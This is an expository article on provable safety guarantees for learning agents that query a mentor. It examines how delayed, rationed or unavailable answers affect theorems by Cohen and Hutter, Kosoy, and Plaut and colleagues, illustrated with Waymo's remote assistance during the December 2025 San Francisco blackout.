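# Safety guarantees for learning agents whose mentor answers late or is sometimes unavailable

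## What a late or missing answer changes for a learning agent

A learning agent is a program or robot that repeatedly chooses actions and uses what it observes to choose better ones later. Most such agents learn by trial and error, which works only where they can recover from their errors. A small body of theory addresses situations where they cannot by letting the agent ask a mentor, a person or another system that can tell it what to do. Researchers have proved that such an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes, but their proofs usually assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. In practice, the answer may come late or not at all.

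### A question at a dark traffic light

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly one-third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistance worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then waits until a worker replies, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Like the agent in the theorems, the car notices a problem, asks, waits, receives a reply, acts on it, and learns. The match is imperfect because the changes in behaviour that Waymo describes come through engineers, who update the software of the whole fleet.

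An agent must first notice that it may need help, and a good agent does not ask every time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a confirmation check that a car may occasionally request. During a power outage one Saturday, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and there was a concentrated spike in requests. How often driverless cars ask in general remains unknown. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for its 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all of them refused to answer.

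The request then crosses a network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, so a request and its reply spend roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. Waiting for a person can take far longer. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can work as long as cars run into trouble seldom and independently of one another, but during the blackout they ran into the same trouble at the same time. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

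Over those eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo says many things can cause such a stop, including congestion, and gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the cars were waiting for an answer. Waymo attributes the slow responses to a backlog of requests. A message and its reply spend at most half a second on the network, so faster connections would have done little for the waiting cars.

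A reply can also arrive on time but no longer fit, because it is based on the situation at the time of the query. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) addresses this problem for robots whose controller runs on a remote computer. The robot keeps carrying out actions it has already planned while the computer works on the next ones. The training method therefore pairs a request made at step t with the actions due from step t + τ onward, where τ is the number of steps the reply takes. A stopped car has less of this problem, though traffic still moves around it.

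Standing still is also an action with consequences. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and a transit vehicle that lost 41 minutes. The comments do not establish whether either car was waiting for a reply. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that if nobody responds to a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Stopping in place and leaving the road are both fallback policies, which determine what an agent does when it has no answer. The safe waiting time, w, is how long the fallback stays safe from a given state, which may be hours in a parking bay but seconds in front of a fire engine.

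After the 20 December blackout, Waymo applied what it had learned by adding a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This came too late to help the cars stuck that day, but the delay won't make it any less useful in the next blackout.

### Terms

Theorists usually describe a sequence of choices like this as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

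Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a version without discounting. Performance counts over a horizon of T steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent never sees the rewards. It learns only from the mentor's answers. They measure the agent by its regret:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (M_t - A_t)\right]$$

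M_t is the reward the mentor earns at step t by following its own policy through its own states. A_t is the reward the agent earns at step t from its own actions in its own states, and 𝔼 is an average over chance. The mentor and agent start in the same state and then move through states separately, so an agent that enters a bad state by mistake keeps losing reward at later steps.

Regret is sublinear if its average per step goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. If total regret is √T, for instance, it rises from 100 over 10,000 steps to 1,000 over a million, while the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step. A growing total is acceptable for lost reward, but not for the risk of a catastrophe, an error that no later action can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses "catastrophe" for irreparable harm of any kind.

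Sublinear regret can still allow near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps, then over 10,000 steps the risk is 1% per step and the regret adds up to 100, which is √T and therefore sublinear. But the agent's chance of getting through all 10,000 steps is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is less than one in 10^43. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret where catastrophe is at stake, meaning that the total must go to zero as T grows. A total of 1/√T would mean about a 1% chance of catastrophe over a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a run of a million. The risk falls between runs of different planned lengths, not as a single run goes on, because the designer of a longer run sets the agent's parameters, such as how readily it asks, to suit that length.

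### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to explain why a learning agent needs a mentor. The agent has two actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever, the other to a state with low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which on its own.

Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Two worlds can look the same at the start, with Heaven behind Action 1 in the first and behind Action 2 in the second. An agent that picks Action 1 with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first world and p(T − 1) in the second. The larger of these is at least (T − 1)/2 for any p, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The agent learns which action leads to Heaven one step after it can use that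 information.

Learning theory mostly avoids the problem by assumption. Some theorists assume that the agent is reset to the start from time to time, or that it can reach every state from every other. Others give the agent enough advance knowledge to avoid the bad actions. Another approach redefines success by comparing the agent only with what a good policy would do from the states the agent has already reached. An agent in Hell gets a perfect score on that measure because no action there is better than any other.

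A mentor who answers before the first step removes the problem with a single query. A slow mentor removes it only if the agent can wait safely for the answer. Suppose the agent has a third action, staying where it is, which gives no reward and no information. If the answer takes τ steps and staying is safe for that long, the agent waits and then goes to Heaven. It loses about τ steps of reward, and this loss does not grow with the horizon. If staying is safe for only w steps and w is smaller than τ, the agent has to guess, as it would without a mentor. With no mentor, an agent that can safely stay forever can avoid Hell by doing so, but it never reaches Heaven, and its regret relative to a mentor who does is again proportional to T.

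### Guidance and labels

An answer that arrives after the agent has left for Hell is still correct, but it is useless in this example because the agent will never face the choice again. If the agent had faced a thousand such choices, each with its own stakes, the same answer might have helped with the other 999.

Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. For late answers, the important distinction is how the agent can use them. An answer is guidance if the agent uses it to choose the action it asked about, and a label if the agent uses it only to improve later decisions. "Go ahead" can be either, depending on when it arrives. After the deadline for choosing the action, an answer has no value as guidance but can still serve as a label, however late it arrives, although the agent will have decided without it.

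The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses the mentor's answers both to choose actions and to improve the agent's predictions. In an unfamiliar state, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. In a familiar state, it follows its own prediction, and at random moments it also asks the mentor, purely to improve that prediction. A late answer would postpone the improvement. It would do more harm to the copying, because the agent would have nothing to copy in the states where its own prediction is least trustworthy.

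Some recent measurements suggest that late labels can do little harm. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests a system that either classifies an image itself or hands it to a human whose accuracy changes over time. Feedback on whether the human had been right came immediately, every ten steps, or never. Without feedback, the system lost at most 0.36 points when the human followed the pattern seen in training. When the human's accuracy temporarily dropped by 0.15, feedback improved the result by up to 0.58 points. These differences are small, but the system had already learned the human's usual pattern, and a misclassified image did not affect later images. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents whose errors change what they face next.

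Lateness can also make the content of a label worse. In human-gated imitation learning, a person watches a robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot learns from what the person does. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) considers people who take over late because they are distracted or because a small error takes time to show. A person who grabs the controls just before the robot hits a tree teaches it how to swerve away from trees, but not how to make the slight correction, some seconds earlier, that would have kept it on its path. Waiting longer helps the robot when a label about an early state arrives late, but not when the mentor only begins to respond in a later and worse state.

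### Four kinds of unavailability

"The mentor is unavailable" can describe several different conditions, and a proof or experiment about one may not apply to the others.

| Condition | What happens to a query | Guidance | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The answer comes τ steps later; τ may be fixed or random | Survives only if the agent can safely hold off acting for τ steps | Arrive τ steps late |
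| Limit on answers | The mentor answers at once, but only so many times | Intact where the agent spends a query, absent elsewhere | Fewer |
| Outage | Nobody answers for a period | None until the period ends | None, unless someone reviews the record later |
| Late feedback on past actions | The agent acts first and hears the verdict afterwards | None from this source | Complete but late |

A limit on queries can be a budget or a fee per query. In one part of their work, Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask at random with probability k/T per step, which uses k queries on average. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) instead charges a fee for each query, so asking is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. It also lets the set of available experts change from round to round, which is a mild form of outage.

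*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates an outage with a human supervisor who gives a robot its rewards and then leaves the room. The robot no longer sees any reward, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The model therefore uses one symbol for "reward not observed" and another for a reward of zero. An agent without that distinction could mistake the supervisor's absence for indifference or permission.

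One condition can also lead to another. In San Francisco, the number of workers on duty was limited, so the surge in requests caused delays. A car waiting at an intersection can't tell a long delay from an outage until the reply comes. An agent that has used all its allowed queries faces an outage for the rest of the horizon. Late feedback is more separate, since an agent may get prompt guidance on what to do next and still wait weeks to learn how an earlier decision turned out.

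In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent observes the state, decides whether to query, sees the answer and acts, all within one step, so answers are never late. They leave cautious learning without a mentor to future work, noting that a mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this problem for an agent that has nobody to ask but can always abstain. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own human supervisor as the number of systems grows. They add that an agent may have to behave safely on its own in the short term even if help will eventually come, but their model doesn't cover that case because help never comes in it. Neither model fits Waymo's cars, which had a mentor who was busy with other cars.

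## Safety guarantees proved for a mentor who answers at once

The existing theorems assume that the mentor is always available and answers before anything in the world changes. They differ more in what the agent knows at the start. In some theorems it has beliefs about an infinite list of possible worlds, in others it has a short list, and in others it can only tell how similar two situations are. In every case, one step of the safety argument fails if the answer is late.

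### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst of the worlds it finds plausible. The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history of events. The list can be infinite, but it must include a correct model. The agent gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight. Cohen and Hutter do not assume that any situation recurs or that the agent can undo its actions.

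At each step the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then looks for the policy π whose expected discounted reward V is highest in the worst of the collected models ν:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all three, while a new action is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third. When β is 0.8, the agent collects only the first two models and tries the new action. When β is 0.95, it collects all three and takes the familiar action.

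An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its current beliefs, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own plan. The agent defers if X > Y + Z, where Z is random positive noise, or if Y = 0. If X is 0.7, Y is 0.4 and Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15.

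Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy in the limit is at least that of the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy continued to have a clearly higher value than the agent's own plan. The agent would then keep deferring and repeatedly observe the results of the mentor's policy. Models that mispredicted those results would lose weight until all the collected models predicted them correctly. The worst-case value of following the mentor would then equal its true value. Since the agent picks the plan with the best worst case, its own plan would be at least as good, contradicting the assumption.

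These results hold in the limit and do not bound the number of queries. For example, if an agent queries its mentor with probability 1/t at step t, that probability goes to zero, but the expected total number of queries grows forever. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives rates for a related agent, which yields to a mentor when its expected value falls to a set threshold. On average, that agent spends on the order of T^(2/3) log T of its first T steps exploring under a mentor's control, and it defers for safety on only a constant number of steps.

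Plaut and colleagues class Cohen and Hutter's reward result with those that measure an agent's performance only from the situation it has already reached. An agent already in Hell would meet such a standard, so a separate theorem is needed to prove that the agent stays out of Hell.

That theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Designers choose a limit on how complex an event can be, measured by the computation needed to recognise it, and a small probability δ. For any event within the limit, there is a β high enough that, with probability 1 − δ, the agent never takes an action that immediately causes the event for the first time. If the event happens, the mentor caused it first. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

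The reasoning relies on a list of models rich enough to include, for each sufficiently simple event, a copy of the true world in which all reward stops once the event happens. Until the event happens, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so no observation can lower the copy's weight relative to the original's. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If β is close enough to 1, the copy must therefore be among the models the agent collects, and any plan that begins by causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. A plan with a positive worst-case value therefore cannot begin by causing the event, and if the agent finds no such plan, Y is zero and it defers.

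When Y is zero, the theorem assumes that the mentor answers immediately. Waiting does not obviously help. If waiting is one of the agent's actions, the agent has already considered every plan that starts with waiting and found that those plans also have a worst case of zero.

Cohen also explained the agent in an AI Alignment Forum post of the same title (michaelcohen, 2020). He notes that the guarantee covers immediate effects. "Taking an action that will probably cause the event later" is also an event, but it may be too complex for the guarantee to cover. More complex events require a higher β, which makes the agent more pessimistic, so it needs more observations before it starts to act on its own. He does not know how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for him to be confident that it is safe.

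Rohin Shah, in a comment on michaelcohen's post, concludes that such an agent might always defer and so be useless. He doubts that a method that ignores what people value can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. An agent that always defers would also be affected most by an absent mentor, since it would need an answer at every step.

Nobody can run the agent as described, because the calculations over all world-models are intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope approximations will preserve the results, but michaelcohen concedes they might ruin the safety guarantee.

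### Traps and a mentor who avoids them

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives the agent a short list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. There are finitely many states and actions, and some states are traps like Hell, where regret grows in proportion to the horizon. Kosoy points out that standard algorithms explore partly at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

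The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take one of the best long-run actions with a probability greater than some p. If p is 0.05, the mentor may choose a harmless but poor action almost 19 times out of 20.

Kosoy's agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis it still holds implies that the mentor would never take that action in this state. If one does, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates the choice to the mentor. If they all give the mentor some chance of taking the action, the agent takes it, because a mentor who never enters traps would not take an unsafe action.

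One far-fetched hypothesis could keep such an agent delegating for a very long time. The agent therefore drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. The probability that it drops the true hypothesis is less than ηN.

The number of delegations stays small because the agent learns from each one. Suppose the agent delegates because, under one hypothesis, the mentor never takes the action in question, while under the hypothesis the agent is following, the mentor takes it with probability greater than p. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the expected information gained from observing the mentor's choice is at least of order ηp. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηp).

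Kosoy uses a discount factor, γ, which gives an effective horizon of T = 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. If η shrinks as T^(−1/4) and the intervals lengthen as T^(1/4), regret is at most of order T^(3/4). With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order T^(1/4), so increasing the effective horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million raises the delegation bound only tenfold. But both bounds also contain a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

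Regret here is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can perform much better than its mentor. If no action is dangerous, for instance, even a mentor who acts at random meets both conditions. Always delegating to the mentor would keep the agent out of traps but might leave it with regret proportional to T.

In this model, delegation is an action the agent can choose. When it does, the mentor acts on the world, and the agent sees the mentor's action and the resulting state within the same round. The agent would learn just as much from seeing the mentor's choice a day later, but the safety of the round depends on the mentor being available immediately. This is because the agent delegates when it does not know that the action it wants to take is safe.

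In Kosoy's proof, the designer must choose the settings in advance for a particular discount factor, and the proof covers only finite lists. With finitely many states and enough time, an agent could in principle ask the mentor about every state. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice.

### Why a shrinking share of questions can be too few

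In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell don't use a list of worlds. At each step the agent sees an input and earns a payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even if every payoff is 0.999, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.37. The agent never sees these payoffs, because one can observe whether a catastrophe happens but not how probable it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, on the same inputs.

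The first result is that if the number of queries is sublinear in T, the worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the agent is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent random draws from the interval between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides that interval into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk that is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how fast risk can change between neighbouring inputs. Because the risk returns to zero at every edge, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next, so the agent has to ask the mentor in each section or guess.

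With a million steps, 1,000 queries, L = 1 and about 32,000 sections, the agent has no answer from the mentor for about 97% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Its average risk is only about 4 in a million per step, but its probability of getting through all the steps is about 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections, that probability is below 1 in 100,000.

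The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, the risk in each would be so small that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

A mentor who answers instantly and never errs is not enough for a guarantee, because the mentor's policy can be any combination of actions across the sections, with no pattern to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with one rule for each value of c, has VC dimension 1. At any single distance, some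 values of c lead to braking and others to driving on, but no value leads to braking at 20 metres and driving on at 10.

A guarantee that relies on finite VC dimension also requires the inputs to be "σ-smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the braking rule does not meet.

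### Asking only in unfamiliar states

The other assumption is local generalization, which lets the agent borrow an answer from a similar state. Write μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π^m(s) for the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.05 apart, using the mentor's answer for one state in the other adds at most 0.005 to the risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone would violate the assumption, and the agent would need a description in which the two were far apart. The agent needs a reliable measure of distance but does not have to know L.

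Their algorithm then works as follows at each step:

1. A prediction method proposes an action.
2. Among the past states in which the agent asked because it was on unfamiliar ground, it considers those where the mentor chose this same action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks, carries out the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
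4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.

Whether a situation counts as familiar therefore depends on the action the agent proposes. If the mentor has only ever told a car to stop in similar situations, a car that proposes to drive on asks the mentor for help.

The safety proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the most risk each can add. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the mentor's action, so its risk equals the mentor's. This step needs an immediate answer. In a familiar state, the mentor has already given the agent's proposed action as the answer for some stored state within ε, so local generalization limits the added risk to Lε. If the proposals differ from the mentor's choice on R steps on average, the total added risk is at most LεR.

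A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but leads to more questions. Plaut and colleagues bound the number of questions by calculating how many unfamiliar states can fit into the space. Among the states where the agent asked and its proposal matched the mentor's answer, any two with the same answer must be more than ε apart, or the later one would have been familiar. If a state consists of n numbers, the count of such states grows at most as 1/ε^n. The agent asks at most R questions where its proposal is wrong.

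The prediction method learns from k further queries at random moments, and a separate reduction, on label budgets, shows that R is then at most of order (T/k)(d log T + 1/σ). Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The total added risk is then at most of order

$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

which goes to zero as T grows, as a guarantee against catastrophe requires. It does so slowly. For n = 1 and L, d and σ all equal to 1, the expression is about 0.47 at a million steps and 0.03 at a trillion, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open.

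### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve little. Without changing the algorithm, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's total added risk is at most R′ for every permissible payoff function, its regret in a Markov decision process is at most (T + 1)R′. If R′ is 0.01 and T is 10,000 steps, the regret is at most about 100 units of reward out of a possible 10,000.

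The proof splits the regret in two by asking what the mentor would have earned in the agent's states. Let s_t and a_t be the agent's state and action at step t, s_t^m the state the mentor would have reached on its own, and r the reward:

$$\text{Regret}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\right]}_{\text{worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

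The loss from worse actions is at most R′ if local generalization holds for rewards too. The loss from worse states is harder to bound, because one wrong action can affect every later step. To bound it, the proof relies on being able to choose what counts as a catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and a single run satisfies the risk bound for every permissible payoff function. One such function is the probability of landing in some chosen set of states. The bound then limits how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to be in that set at any step. Since this works for any set, the agent's states cannot be much worse than the mentor's, and the loss over T steps is at most T times R′.

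Multiplying the risk bound by T gives the final result. Regret and the number of queries are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The regret bound alone would permit near-certain catastrophe, as any sublinear bound can, but the algorithm also satisfies the stricter bound on added risk.

The earlier algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell needs more queries, of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), but its bound on catastrophe shrinks faster, as T^(−1/(2n+1)). They left open whether an agent could also earn high reward with few queries when some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues answered that question in their 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

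The exponent makes the guarantee weak in all but the simplest settings. The random queries alone take up a share k/T = T^(−1/(2n+2)) of all steps:

| Numbers that describe a state (n) | Share of steps with a random query, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |

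A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that with data collected beforehand, the agent could avoid having to ask questions across the whole space. The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

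### Two sorts of query

Plaut and colleagues include a table that compares when the agent sees the answer to a query in each of their models. In standard online learning, where every mistake can be repaired, the agent sees the answer after choosing its action. It sees the answer before choosing its action in their model of avoiding catastrophe and in Markov decision processes with irreversible actions.

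The algorithm's prediction method comes from standard online learning and, as is standard there, fixes its proposal before the mentor answers. In one version, it gives a weight to each of many candidate policies and draws its proposal from their weighted vote. After each random query, it reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently from the mentor. If the state is familiar, the agent carries out its proposal even when the mentor's answer contradicts it.

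These random queries ask for labels, and the queries in unfamiliar states ask for guidance:

| | Guidance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | The nearest relevant past query is more than ε away | At random, with probability k/T per step |
| Effect on the current action | The agent takes the mentor's action | None |
| What the agent keeps | The state and the answer, to judge what is familiar | New weights for the candidate policies |
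| Growth of the bound with T | T^(n/(n+1)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The agent stores the answers to the two sorts of query in separate memories. A label never makes a state familiar, and guidance improves the predictions only if a random query happens to fall on the same step, in which case one answer serves as both label and guidance. The earlier algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell does not separate the two, because in their model the agent always takes the mentor's action when it asks.

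Most of the queries in the bound are for labels. With n = 1, two possible actions and states spread over an interval of length 1, a run of a million steps involves about 32,000 random queries for labels. The bound on queries for guidance is a few thousand, up to a constant factor. Only a minority of the queries therefore need an immediate answer.

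## Guarantees when answers are rationed or the mentor is often away

Most of the queries in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues ask for labels, so a mentor with little time can save most of it by answering fewer of these. In *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) had already worked out how much a learner loses with fewer labels when it chooses among N candidate policies, which this literature calls experts. At each step the learner follows one candidate and may then ask what the right action was, but only k times in T steps. Regret compares the learner with the best single candidate on the same steps, so every mistake is repairable.

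### One label in a hundred

The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* gives a simple algorithm for this problem. Like the prediction method of Plaut and colleagues, it keeps a weight for each candidate and requests a label with probability k/T at each step. It differs in dividing every candidate's loss by k/T after each label, before lowering the weights.

The division makes up for the labels the learner never sees. If the learner asks 1% of the time, each loss it sees counts as 100 losses, so on average the estimate equals the true loss. The learner has to ask at random, because an opponent that knew which steps would have labels could make a bad candidate look good on exactly those steps.

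Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to any algorithm that learns from a label at every step. Suppose such an algorithm has regret of at most R(T) over T steps, where R is a concave function, meaning that it grows ever more slowly or at a constant rate. With k labels on average, the regret is then at most

$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

To prove this, they run the original algorithm only on the labeled steps. If there are k of them, its regret on those steps is at most R(k). Because a coin toss picked the steps, they are a fair sample, and the regret over the whole run is on average T/k times as large. The number of labels varies by chance, but since R is concave, this variation cannot raise the average regret on the labeled steps above R(k).

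With 100 candidates, a standard regret bound is R(T) = √(T ln 100 / 2), or about 1,500 over a million steps. If the learner sees only 10,000 labels, R(10,000) is about 152, and multiplying by 100 to cover all million steps gives about 15,000. Seeing only 1% of the labels therefore raises the bound tenfold. The textbook's theorem gives a bound of about 30,000 here. These last two figures bound the expected regret. The textbook's bound for a single run, which holds with 99% probability, is about 240,000.

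Choosing better questions cannot improve much on this in the worst case. Even with only two candidates, no learner can guarantee a regret below 0.14T/√k, which is 1,400 here. The textbook's proof uses a biased coin that lands on one side 50.25% of the time, and the learner isn't told which side. After 10,000 tosses, the learner has at least a 28% chance of choosing the wrong side, which would add 0.005 to its regret per step. Over a million steps, its expected regret is therefore at least 1,400.

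Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the number of labels needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of T for the average regret to go to zero. But it falls slowly. With 100 candidates, the formula above guarantees an average regret of at most 0.001 per step only after about 2.3 million labels, however long the run is.

### When one candidate is always right

Suppose instead that one of the candidates never errs, there are two possible actions, and the learner follows the majority of the candidates that have matched every label so far. Each labeled mistake then rules out at least half of those candidates. With 100 candidates and a label at every step, the learner makes at most six mistakes. If only 1% of steps are labeled, it makes at most about 600 on average, because about one mistake in 100 is labeled.

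Rationing increases the total by a factor of 100 here, instead of 10, but it is still 25 times smaller than 15,000. Plaut and colleagues rely on this case, since they find the usual bounds of order √T too weak for their final result. They can do so because they assume a known policy class. The smaller total no longer applies if the mentor is inconsistent or the class leaves out the mentor's policy.

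Queries help more if the answers arrive in time to use. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner that can ask for the best action before it acts and sees feedback only on the steps where it asks. Its regret is at most of order T² ln N / k², up to a factor of two. In the example with 100 candidates, 10,000 queries do not improve the bound, but 100,000 lower it from about 4,800 to about 900. On each step where it asks, the learner does at least as well as any fixed candidate could, and these gains offset some of its losses on other steps.

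### Asking where the candidates disagree

Asking at random wastes many questions on situations the learner already understands. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that asks only when it is unsure. At each step it must either give an answer that meets a set accuracy or say that it doesn't know, and it sees the right answer only after a "don't know". If it gives a single wrong answer, the whole run fails. The number of "don't knows" must stay below a fixed limit even if an adversary picks the situations.

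The simplest such learner keeps a list of the candidates that fit every label so far. If they all agree, it gives their answer. If any two disagree, it answers "I don't know", and the label it then receives rules out at least one of them. With 100 candidates, one of them always right, the learner needs at most 99 labels and makes no mistakes, whereas with 10,000 random labels it could make 600 mistakes.

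Some kinds of policy are much harder to learn this way. For rules of the form "brake if conditions 3, 7 and 12 all hold", with 40 possible conditions, Li and colleagues note that a learner allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never err may need on the order of 2^20 labels, about a million. Noisy answers also raise the number of labels needed. If each yes-or-no answer depends partly on chance, estimating a single probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 labels.

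A "don't know" also doesn't specify what the agent does at that step. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats this form of learning as a special case in which abstaining has a finite penalty and a wrong answer an infinite one. That fits an agent with a safe fallback policy. If the mentor goes away, the list of candidates stops shrinking, so the agent still makes no mistakes but abstains every time the remaining candidates disagree. If the mentor answers a random 1% of the queries, the limit of 99 abstentions becomes an average of up to 9,900, and if the mentor never returns, there is no limit.

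Other methods tolerate mistakes by the learner or the mentor. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) deals with a mentor whose answers are noisy. The learner needs many of these answers to identify the best action in states where the margin is small, meaning that the best action barely stands out from the next best. The bounds on regret and queries depend on how often the optimal policy reaches such states. Small-margin states that only the learner reaches do not worsen the bounds, which helps because a learner in training visits many of them. However, a bound on regret does not rule out catastrophe.

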